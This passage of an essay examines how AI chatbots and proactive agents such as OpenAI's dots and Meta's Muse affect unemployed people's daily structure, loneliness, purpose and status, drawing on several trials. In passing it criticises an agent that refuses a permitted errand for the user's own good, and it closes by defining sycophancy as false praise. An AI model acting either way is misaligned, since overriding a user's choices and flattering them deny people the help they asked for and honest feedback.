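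Those programmes mostly consisted of fixed lessons, whereas a chatbot can respond to what a user writes. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 people who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points among people with access to Therabot and by less than three among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the comparison group received nothing, so a good workbook might have achieved some of the same improvement. Still, the trial makes it hard to argue that only a human can help a depressed person become more active. It leaves open whether a chatbot can also give structure to an unemployed person's week, because a person can feel less depressed and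 still have no regular commitments.

### Deadlines and money at stake

People who know they put things off can try to make their plans harder to abandon, for instance by setting deadlines. In one experiment from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks, with a penalty for lateness. One group had a deadline each week, another chose its own deadlines, and a third could hand in everything at the end. The students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, those with a single final deadline found the fewest, and those who chose their own came in between. Self-set deadlines therefore helped, but the students did not choose them as well as the experimenters did.

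These deadlines carried a penalty, which a date that an assistant puts in a calendar usually doesn't. A user can add one through a commitment contract, an agreement to lose something if they fail to do what they said they would. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested such a contract with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could pay their own money into an account for six months and then take a urine test, and if they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group. The difference persisted in a surprise test a year after the start.

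Neither experiment involved people without jobs, and financial stakes are a poor fit for this group. A man living on benefits who forfeits £50 for missing three runs loses part of his food budget, and he may have missed them because he was ill. A promise to another person costs nothing and can be adjusted when circumstances change. If he has agreed to run with a neighbour, she can see that he has a cold and suggest Friday instead. An assistant can help arrange either kind of commitment, but whether it may hold him to one after he changes his mind is a separate ethical question.

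### Agents that do the task themselves

The assistants that technology companies promoted most heavily in late 2026 have a different purpose. They are proactive agents, meant to save people effort by doing things for them. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts its user connects. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", for instance by noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal.

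Meta released its rival, Muse, to American adults on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Users can ask for a year-long exercise plan or help starting a business, and Meta says Muse then "advances the work on its own" (quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

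Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written that a personal AI agent "will free up time for the things you enjoy". This is attractive to a parent with a full-time job, but an unemployed person already has more free time than they want, and every errand an agent takes over adds a little more. Moore (2026) makes the complaint more rudely in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, a TechRadar opinion piece with a tagline accusing Muse of wanting to "take the life out of your life".

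The case for worrying that AI assistants will displace people's own activity is so far mostly an inference. Muse has been available for three months and Dots for just over two, so nobody can yet have long-term data on what their users have stopped doing. The inference has some support. Fetching wood was one of the few tasks left to the men of Marienthal, and an AI agent aiming for efficiency would have arranged delivery. Early retirees also seem to lose mental abilities they stop using. But activity has little independent connection with mental health, so losing an errand may matter only when the person loses something else too.

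What people without jobs lose when an AI agent runs an errand for them depends on the errand. An hour on hold with a benefits office fills part of a morning, but hardly anyone would miss it, and a mistake on the form could cost a month's rent. An agent should handle the call and the form if the user wants it to. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark the company introduced in November, measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, including government paperwork. Better scores on such tasks would be good news for people who have little money and many forms to fill out.

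Shopping is harder to classify. A working mother may be glad to stop going to the supermarket, but a widower who walks to the same shop at ten every morning gets a reason to dress, some exercise and a cashier who would ask after him if he stopped coming. Forlini lists ordering groceries among the tasks in LifeVal, alongside finding and booking classes. An agent tested on whether it finished the task would get credit for both, although a class gives the user somewhere to be and a grocery delivery may take that away.

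A single task can contain both kinds of effort. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a clash in the shifts at a volunteer event and helps the organiser rearrange them. Few people enjoy moving names around a spreadsheet, but ringing the volunteers to ask who could swap may be how the organiser got to know them and why they come back next year.

An agent can't tell from a list of purchases which tasks a person would miss. It can ask whether a task takes them out of the house, whether anyone expects to see them, and whether they would like to get better at it. The person may not know what they would miss until they stop doing the task, so the agent should ask again after a few weeks. OpenAI's agents already wait for approval before starting a refund request. The approval screen could also offer to do a task for the user, do it with them or leave it alone. The user should decide when the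 agent leaves a task alone, because an agent that refused to order groceries for a tired man because he needed a walk would be treating him like a child.

### One week with two assistants

Consider a 52-year-old man who planned deliveries for a furniture maker until the firm laid him off in September. He lives alone, wants another job and can pay his rent until spring. Suppose first that his assistant completes as many of his tasks as it can.

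On Monday the assistant shows him twelve job applications, which he approves over coffee. On Tuesday his groceries arrive, so he doesn't go to the market. On Wednesday it moves him to a cheaper insurance policy and orders a birthday present for his sister. On Thursday he has a fifteen-minute video call with the employment office, and the assistant has prepared a record of his job search for it. It has also scheduled a run for Friday at eight, which he moves to Saturday and then deletes. He has saved money and sent more applications than he would have managed alone. Apart from the video call, he has not had to be anywhere or finish anything by a particular time.

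Now suppose the assistant begins by asking what he misses about the job. He says he liked being the person who sorted out the vans at seven in the morning. The assistant finds a charity that collects used furniture on Tuesdays and needs someone to plan the route. It also finds a job club that meets at the library on Thursdays at two, where members read each other's applications. It checks whether volunteering would affect his benefits and drafts a message to the charity. He rewrites the message, sends it and rings the coordinator himself.

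The two commitments take about six hours a week, but they also affect other days. He has to look at the addresses on Monday evening, because the drivers leave at half past eight. He has to finish an application by Wednesday night, because five people will read it the next day. He buys his groceries on the way home from the charity. The assistant still changes his insurance and fills in his forms, since he is glad to be rid of both.

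This version could also go wrong. He might send fewer applications and miss one that an employer would have answered. The charity might be so badly organised that nobody notices whether he comes, and then volunteering would fill a slot in his calendar but give him very little structure. Unlike many retired volunteers, he also needs a wage, and neither commitment will pay his rent in April.

On Tuesday of the fourth week he wakes up feeling low and decides to stay in bed. At twenty past eight one of the drivers rings to ask where the route is. He may get up, or he may tell the driver that he can't face it today and send the addresses from his phone. If it happens again because he dislikes the work, the assistant can help him give the charity proper notice and look for something that suits him better.

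## Social contact: what happens when people talk to an AI every day

The social contact Jahoda had in mind is regular, unchosen and outside the family, and at work it is usually mutual. A delivery driver needs the dispatcher to plan his round, while she relies on him to finish it and sometimes complains to him about her sore knees.

Conversation with an AI has few of these qualities. The AI is available at any hour, so users never have to turn up at a set time. They choose it, and can change its manner or close the app when it annoys them. It isn't a relative, but it can't invite them to a barbecue or introduce them to other people. It doesn't need company, so they can't give it any. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when someone confides in a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend also loses a conversation.

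Much of the value of colleagues may lie in being useful to them and respected by them, so the most important effect of an AI may be on how much its users see other people. Talking to an AI might give a shy man the confidence to phone an old colleague, or it might take up the evening when he would have phoned. Researchers call the replacement of time with people by time with an AI "displacement", and several experiments have looked for it.

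### A month of daily conversations

The largest experiment took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. This group could use any AI tool and talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants in total, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

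The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out rival predictions beforehand. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words or encourage them to brood. People who felt calmer might see more of their friends, or find the AI so convenient that they made less effort to see anyone. The surveys therefore asked participants to rate their loneliness and say how often they lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. Participants also counted the lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week, and their meetings with friends and relatives.

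The results supported the pessimistic predictions. People who had the daily conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the other half, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time with friends and family, although they rated the conversations as pleasant. A company that judged its chatbot by how much people liked each conversation would have missed the harm.

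Fréget and colleagues describe the effects as consistently adverse, but the effects could still be small. They had planned for about 8,000 people to finish the study, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of loneliness. The gap in status between employed and unemployed people is more than fifteen times as large.

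Comparing daily AI conversation with life as usual shows whether people would be better off if someone advised them to take it up, but not whether the AI itself caused the harm. Writing about their troubles in a notebook every evening for a month might also make people gloomier. Participants knew what the researchers had asked them to do, which may have influenced their answers about feelings, though probably less so their count of dinners they ate alone. Some people in the comparison group presumably used AI for personal matters anyway, which would make the measured difference smaller.

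The researchers planned separate analyses by age, gender, relationship status, remote working and initial loneliness, but not by employment status. The effect on people without jobs could be weaker than average, because they have fewer lunches with colleagues to lose, or stronger, because they have more hours in which an AI could take the place of another person.

### Compared with a stranger, a journal and a word game

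UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller Canadian trial in which 296 first-semester university students did one of three things every day for two weeks. Some texted another student whom the researchers had picked at random, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote a single sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

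The journal gave students a small daily task without a conversation, so the chatbot's failure to beat it suggests that the conversation added nothing lasting. The human pairs showed that two weeks of texting can reduce loneliness, so the short trial and the use of text cannot alone explain the chatbot's failure. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues chose new students because they were at a vulnerable point in life. Like people who have just lost a job, many had recently left the people they were used to seeing.

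The comparison slightly favored the human partners, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Students might also have run into their texting partners on campus. Such meetings are an ordinary advantage of human contact, but they mean the trial compared more than the messages. New students are also surrounded by people looking for friends, unlike a sixty-year-old man whose factory has closed.

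In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games, which involved no social contact. Both groups spent this time alone with words on a screen, so a difference between them would have pointed to the companionship. The researchers found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

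This doesn't contradict the French result, because with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects several times larger than the smallest one the French researchers could detect. The people who most wanted company also tended to see more human qualities in Replika, and people who saw more of these qualities reported that it had more impact on their relationships with family and friends. The scale counted both help and harm as impact, so it doesn't show whether they were better or worse off.

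OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal topics or anything they liked. An overview on an app maker's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), reports that these variations made no significant difference to the main outcomes. People who chose to talk for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But the length of use was not randomly assigned, so loneliness may have led people to talk more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

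Participants were randomly assigned conversation topics, and said at the beginning and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that preference for a human fell by 10.3% among those who had personal conversations every day, while preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who could talk about anything, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Impersonal conversations hardly changed either preference, so confiding in ChatGPT, and not just using it, seems to have made people keener to confide in it again. These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them, but five minutes a day with a general assistant was enough to shift them.

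Shi and colleagues argue that most people come to confide in an AI unintentionally, after they ask for help with a task, mention something personal and get a kind reply. A job seeker who asks for help with her fortieth cover letter, for example, could easily mention the thirty-nine rejections and begin to confide in the assistant. Around a quarter of users in an American survey had turned to AI for emotional support at some point, though such exchanges make up only about 3% of conversations on general platforms.

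### Giving up AI for two weeks

Advice to avoid companion apps would miss most of the problem if the other 97% of conversations also displaced human contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by taking AI away from people who used it mostly for practical purposes. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites.

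All the participants had agreed to give up AI for money, and the researchers asked all of them to do so for at least a day. This makes it less likely that the groups differed simply because one of them felt it was on a digital detox. The study also examines habits that participants had formed themselves, which avoids a weakness of trials that ask people to start talking to a chatbot.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. People in this group also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt somewhat better supported. Their mood and general well-being did not clearly change, and neither did the time they spent working. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

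About 42% of the fourteen-day group said their social lives had improved, and as many noticed little or no change. Some mentioned having more free time or paying more attention during conversations. About 8% said they had turned to people for things they would normally have asked an AI, such as getting a recipe from a relative or trying out ideas on colleagues. The contact matters more here than the information. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which even minimal exchanges with other people improved mood and strengthened the sense of belonging, and people often start such exchanges with a practical question.

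These effects are small, and the trial has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group, who could earn less than $6 for keeping to the rules, had dropped out by the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn $80. Adjusting for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing answers. About a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days had used AI when they shouldn't have, which probably made the measured effect smaller. People who would not give up AI for $40 a week never entered the trial, and they may be the ones who depend on it most.

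An employed person who asks an AI for help with spreadsheets instead of asking colleagues still sees them at lunch. For someone without a job, asking a neighbour about a dripping tap may be the only conversation of the day, so losing it could matter more. But some unemployed people feel that they already ask too much of their friends and family. If an assistant helps a man with his benefits form, he can visit his brother without needing a favour. The trial wasn't about people without jobs, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

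### What a year of use can show

Experiments lasting a few weeks can't show what happens when people talk to an AI for years. Longer studies follow people who choose how much to use it, so selection can affect their results. If lonely people are more likely to take up chatbots, users will be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots do them no harm.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to find out whether loneliness or social chatbot use came first. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over twelve months. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys.

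Moen reports that Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce connection. Folk and Dunn called these analyses exploratory and urged caution. Even when chatbot use comes before isolation, something else may have caused both. For example, losing a job in March may lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in April and to feel isolated by August.

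Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at displacement by surveying 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional and user-made characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to continue, and came to use it more for companionship and disclose more about themselves. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After the researchers controlled for in-person time, chatbot use had no clear link with well-being.

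We would see this pattern if chatbots displaced human contact, but we would see much the same pattern if loneliness drove people to chatbots. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so some users may have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. The effect they attribute to lost contact is also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them.

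The French and American experiments are therefore better evidence that AI use can reduce human contact, even though they were short. The longer studies make it less likely that the problem disappears once the novelty wears off. None of these studies is evidence that talking to an AI makes the average user much lonelier, though some users may benefit while others are harmed.

### Isolated and well-connected users

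An earlier survey from the same Stanford laboratory suggests that people with the fewest friends may be among those made worse off by AI companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chats. Among people with small offline social networks, intensive use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the app. But intensive users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful reported high well-being. Zhang's research paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), concludes that the association between chatbot use and well-being depends on how people use chatbots and on their social lives offline.

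Fewer than 12% of these users named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but about half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". An assistant therefore can't rely on the purpose a person gave when signing up. A single survey also can't show that the chatbots caused anyone's unhappiness, because unhappy people with few friends have good reasons to look for company wherever they can get it.

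In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore, argue that the benefits and risks of AI companions fall unevenly, and that asking whether companions are good or bad overlooks this. As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) illustrates, a person with plenty of friends can practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it with a friend, while a person with no friends may only ever practise.

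Some evidence from China supports them. Moen describes a study that surveyed 1,200 college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but only if they already had strong support from people. Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about social situations, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness. As with the other surveys, something the researchers did not measure may explain the difference between the groups.

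Crédoc, a French research centre, found that 23% of people under 40 use an AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. These users have more active social lives than average but still feel lonely. They may see plenty of people but have no one they can talk to about a redundancy or a divorce, and joining another club would not necessarily solve that.

People without jobs aren't necessarily isolated. In the European research that Chan and colleagues reviewed, unemployed people saw friends and family as often as before. An assistant would need to know whom a person sees and whom they can confide in, which their employment status doesn't reveal. A retired man with a choir and two close friends can probably chat with an AI every evening without much risk. A dismissed man of the same age who used to talk mainly to colleagues may be at more risk, even if he has as many contacts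 in his phone.

### Relief, and people with nobody to call

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments first reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people felt less lonely after talking to a friendly chatbot for fifteen minutes. This helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* explains that a warm, upbeat chatbot worked best, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had no effect.

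The researchers also had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Moen reports that the 922 people who completed this part were significantly less lonely after the conversation than a comparison group on four of the seven days. Feeling heard by the chatbot mattered more than how capable it was. The chatbots were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones can probably provide at least as much relief.

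This is compatible with the harm found in France, because the two experiments measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt just after talking, while the French researchers asked them about their lives after a month. A person can feel better after each conversation and still have gone out to dinner less often by the end of the month. The student trial fits this pattern, since its chatbot brought no lasting improvement over a journal. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known that they get from a person. That may be why feeling heard for a quarter of an hour doesn't have a lasting benefit.

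Older people who live alone may have more to gain, because they have less human contact for an AI to displace. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is encouraging, but people often join such programmes when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. An earlier meta-analysis of 14 studies, which Moen also describes, found that software designed to build a relationship with its users reduced loneliness by 0.55 standard deviations. Most of those studies were tiny and had a high risk of bias.

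The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships "but it's not nothing". Some people realistically have no one else to talk to on a given evening. A woman who looks after a husband with dementia, for example, can't go to a choir, and her friends are asleep when he wakes at three in the morning. The finding that students felt better after texting another student is little use to her. Her alternative to a chatbot is lying awake alone, and there is fairly good evidence that chatbots provide short-term relief compared with that.

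At other times, people have nobody to talk to only because nobody has arranged it. The isolated older people in the BASIL+ trial became less depressed after trained, paid workers rang them once a week. A council that replaced such calls with a chatbot would be causing the lack of human contact that it used to justify the chatbot. The woman caring for her husband may also be able to choose human company during the day, if a nearby charity can send a volunteer to sit with him for two hours.

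### When to offer company and when to arrange it

When someone wants to talk, an assistant should usually talk. A warm conversation will probably make a lonely man's night easier, and refusing him would not get him a friend. He may also have a good reason to talk to an AI first, for instance if he hasn't yet told his wife that he has lost his job. After listening, the assistant can help him work out how to tell her.

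It is harder to justify an assistant that starts such conversations every day. If it asked each morning how the user was feeling, it would come close to the routine that left French participants lonelier. The harm might be small, or a better-designed conversation might avoid it, but the company should have evidence of one or the other before making a daily chat the default. A more useful morning message would remind the user that a former colleague is still waiting for a reply.

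An assistant should do less to encourage social contact when the question is practical. If a retired man asks how to prune an apple tree, the assistant should tell him. If he has said that he would like to see more people, it could add that the allotment society holds a pruning morning on Saturday, or suggest talking to his neighbour, who has three apple trees. It should not make him ask the neighbour before it will answer, and it should stop making such suggestions if he finds them tiresome. Some questions also need a quick and private answer, such as how to fill in a benefits form that is due on Friday.

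When an assistant helps arrange contact, it should look for the kind that a job used to provide, which is regular and involves people who need you. A repair workshop that meets every Saturday doesn't have to be organised again each time, as coffee with an old friend does. It brings a man into contact with people he didn't choose, and they need him to mend the lamps. He doesn't have to be good at making friends, because the lamps give everyone something to talk about. If he is too anxious to walk in alone, the assistant could rehearse the first conversation with him and ask the organiser whether someone can meet him at the door.

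Shi and colleagues want assistants to tell users when a practical conversation has turned into emotional support, and to occasionally encourage them to share their concerns with a friend, a relative or a professional. They have not tested these measures. A standard reminder to talk to family could hurt someone whose problems involve their family. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can be more specific, and might ask a woman whether the cousin who helped her through her last redundancy would be a good person to ring.

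The assistant can also ask every few weeks whom she has seen lately. If she has begun to ring her cousin on Sundays, her evening conversations with the AI are probably doing no harm. If she used to go to a quiz on Wednesdays and now stays in to chat, the assistant should mention it and offer to help her go back. If she says she never liked the quiz, it can ask what she would like to do on Wednesdays instead.

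## Collective purpose and status: being needed and being recognised

A man who mends lamps at a Saturday repair workshop has company, but people also go home with working lamps and know who fixed them. In Jahoda's terms, he has collective purpose and status as well as social contact. Unemployed people fall furthest behind in status, and purpose has the largest independent weight of the five latent functions in Paul and colleagues' figures. An assistant can easily produce the feelings that go with both by thanking users for their help or praising their ideas. Whether this helps them depends on what purpose and status consist of.

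### Feelings and facts

Being useful means that someone is better off because of what you do, and feeling useful means believing this. Being respected means that other people think well of you and treat you accordingly, and feeling respected means believing that they do. A good job usually provides all four, but a person can easily have some without the others.

Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, draws on a study of upper-class American women in the 1980s who didn't need jobs and raised money for hospitals and orchestras. One influential volunteer told the researcher, apparently embarrassed, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." She felt useful but doubted that she was. Conversely, a grandmother who collects the children from school every day may consider herself a burden even though her daughter could not keep a job without her. The duc de Saint-Simon, whose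 memoirs Collier also discusses, held one of the highest ranks at Versailles but felt constantly slighted. A man whose friends praise his novel out of kindness feels respected as a writer but isn't.

Usefulness and respect also don't always go together. The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four goods that people get from work besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. In one of their examples, a lonely gravedigger can see that her work matters but gets no recognition for it. Some people in finance before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and prestige while contributing little or doing harm. The philosopher Michael Sandel, quoted in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, thinks that much popular resentment comes from seeing prestige go to those who manage money rather than those who produce valuable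 goods. An assistant that finds someone a useful role may therefore not improve their standing.

### Why an assistant cannot supply them by itself

The argument against relying on an assistant for purpose or status has three premises. The first is that a person has purpose only if someone really benefits from what they do. The second is that a person has status only if people whose judgement counts think well of them. The third is that an assistant doesn't really need the help it appears to need, and its praise doesn't come from someone whose judgement counts. If all three are true, an assistant can help its users find purpose and status but can't itself provide either.

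People who want to be useful take feeling useful as a sign that they are, and few would knowingly settle for the feeling alone. The questionnaires behind the statistics measure how useful and respected people feel, so a convincing illusion might protect their mental health just as well for as long as it lasted. But if the refugees who counted their neighbours had learned that someone was throwing their figures away, they would have had good reason to feel cheated, however happy the previous weeks had been.

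The first premise is easiest to test on a pet. The rabbits of Marienthal would have gone hungry if nobody had fed them, so feeding them was useful even though they couldn't thank anyone. A virtual pet, a cartoon animal that its owner feeds and washes on a phone, can impose much the same routine, but no animal goes hungry if the owner forgets. It may benefit a retired woman by giving her a reason to get up. If she looks after it with a grandson who loves the pet, he benefits too, and she then has a purpose that involves him.

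A companion app that tells its user it was lonely without him displays a need, as a virtual pet does. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that human relationships involve sacrifices, such as driving a friend home from the airport when you hate driving. A user can't do a chatbot such a favour. That would change if an AI system had interests of its own, since looking after it would then benefit someone. But the app's words are poor evidence of a real need, because a company can write "I missed you" into its product whether or not the system needs anything.

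Training an AI is a harder case. Suppose a lift engineer, laid off at 59, spends his mornings correcting an AI system's answers about old lifts. If his corrections change the system's answers, they help the young engineer who later asks about one of those lifts and the people who ride in it. The work then has a real purpose, even though the system gains nothing it could care about.

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) gives four criteria for judging how much of an achievement the engineer's corrections are: how valuable the result is, how far it depends on the person's own actions rather than luck, how much effort or dedication it took, and how freely the person took it on. The engineer does well on value and effort. His own part in the result is less certain, because thousands of other people also make corrections and nobody can tell which one prevented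 a breakdown. He may also be helping to replace his former colleagues. A weekly call with two apprentices would reach fewer people, but he would hear whether the lift worked, and the apprentices could thank him.

Danaher and Nyholm worry more broadly that automation opens "achievement gaps" by taking over the steps that connect a worker's effort to a valuable result. People who maintain the machines contribute only indirectly, like a band's road crew, and people who carry out a machine's instructions lose the chance to use their judgement. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the weak claim that such gaps may appear from the strong claim that automation leaves fewer chances for achievement overall. Even the weak claim should concern designers, because new chances for some people do not help those who have lost theirs. The weak claim also applies outside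 paid work. For example, a volunteer who reads out a speech that an AI assistant wrote has achieved very little.

A hobby can give someone's life meaning even if no one else benefits. A woman who carves spoons in her shed and shows them to nobody, for example, has what Gheaus and Herzog call excellence. Their example is the young Marx, who struggled with difficult ideas while he was lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether they would ever help anyone. But the carver doesn't have collective purpose, which by definition involves other people, and she may still miss it.

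An assistant can do more for the carver than for someone who wants to be needed. It can explain why the bowl of a spoon keeps splitting and suggest a harder project when she is ready, as long as she does the carving herself. Her hobby may also survive competition from machines better than a championship does, because a machine that carves better spoons does not make hers any worse. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles in the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019 because he felt that even the best human player was no longer at the top. His fellow players still admired him, but he had valued being the best, and a machine could take that away.

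### Whose judgement counts

An online game guild tests the second premise. A guild is a standing team of players who take on challenges too hard for one person. Suppose an unemployed woman is her guild's healer. She keeps the others alive, and on Thursday evenings twenty people can't start without her. Although the dragon they fight is imaginary, they depend on her and know how hard her part is. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) calls games trivial because winning one serves no higher purpose, but insists that players can develop real skills and form real friendships. By the standards of both premises, the healer has some purpose and some status.

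Now suppose the company secretly replaces the other players with AI characters that thank her just as warmly. Her evenings feel the same, but nobody's fun depends on her any more and nobody admires her. If she would mind finding out, she wanted more than the experience of being needed and admired.

But her status may not extend beyond the guild. Her brother may think she is wasting her time, and her adviser at the employment office will not count what she does there as work. Respect from people who share a hobby may therefore do little to reduce the stigma of being out of work. An assistant should ask whose respect a person misses before suggesting where to find it.

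An AI may judge some work, such as a translation, more accurately than the translator's neighbours can, but an accurate assessment is not yet respect. A chess program can likewise rate a move highly without admiring the player. The assessment can lead to respect if other people rely on it, as employers rely on a machine-marked exam. For example, the translator's standing rises when an agency trusts the result and gives her work.

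### Purpose and status without a wage

Nobody in these cases is paid, which raises the question of how much purpose and status depend on jobs. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, the economist Susskind (2023) argues that the connection varies with the person, the job and the period. Plato and Aristotle thought manual work made people unfit to be citizens. In the United Kingdom, almost 40% of people think their own work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. In a survey of seventeen advanced economies, only 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their life meaning. Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give life meaning but is not necessary. The survey can also be read as more favourable to work, which was among the three most common answers in twelve of the seventeen countries.

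People have long found meaning in faith, family, leisure and play. Stevenson reports in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that people in poor countries are less satisfied with their lives than people in rich ones, but more likely to say that their lives have an important purpose. The difference in purpose disappears once researchers take religion into account. The Japanese government has recently begun asking people about *ikigai*, an everyday word for what makes life worth living. Volunteering and taking part in community life were much more closely related to *ikigai* than income was. This may be partly because people with a sense of purpose are more willing to volunteer.

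People can also have status without a job, but this can have other drawbacks. Collier describes the Italian Americans of Boston's West End in the 1950s, who mostly had insecure manual jobs and gave them little thought. They ranked one another by loyalty to a close circle of relatives and old friends, and by skill in conversation. They also bullied boys who did too well at school, and mistrusted outsiders. A job can give people standing among strangers who don't know their family. Advice to rely on community is hard to follow for someone without such a circle, and a definite task, such as mending lamps, may be an easier place to start.

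Gheaus and Herzog think it matters that jobs provide excellence, contribution, community and recognition mainly because most people spend so much of the week at work that they can't pursue these goods anywhere else. They think this would matter less if people had shorter hours or an unconditional basic income. Unemployed people already have the time, though usually not the money. If Gheaus and Herzog are right, unemployed people with enough money should be able to find these goods outside a job, as many retirees do.

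An essay in the New Statesman (2019) argues that a society without work would undermine the relationships that make life meaningful. Danaher argues that machines able to free everyone from jobs would probably also take over much scientific and charitable work. He therefore recommends a life of games and crafts, with plenty of time for friends and family. This advice may underrate how much people need particular people. A father in hospital would still need his daughter to visit, even if a machine visited more often.

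Susskind notes that present evidence comes from societies organised around work, so it can't show what would happen if most adults stopped working. But a person who lost a job this year lives in such a society, so the long history of people finding meaning without jobs may be less immediately useful to her than to a retiree.

### Praise from a machine

In AI research, sycophancy means telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. It amounts to false recognition, because users receive praise although nobody has judged their work to be good. Someone with forty rejection letters may be especially glad to hear that praise.

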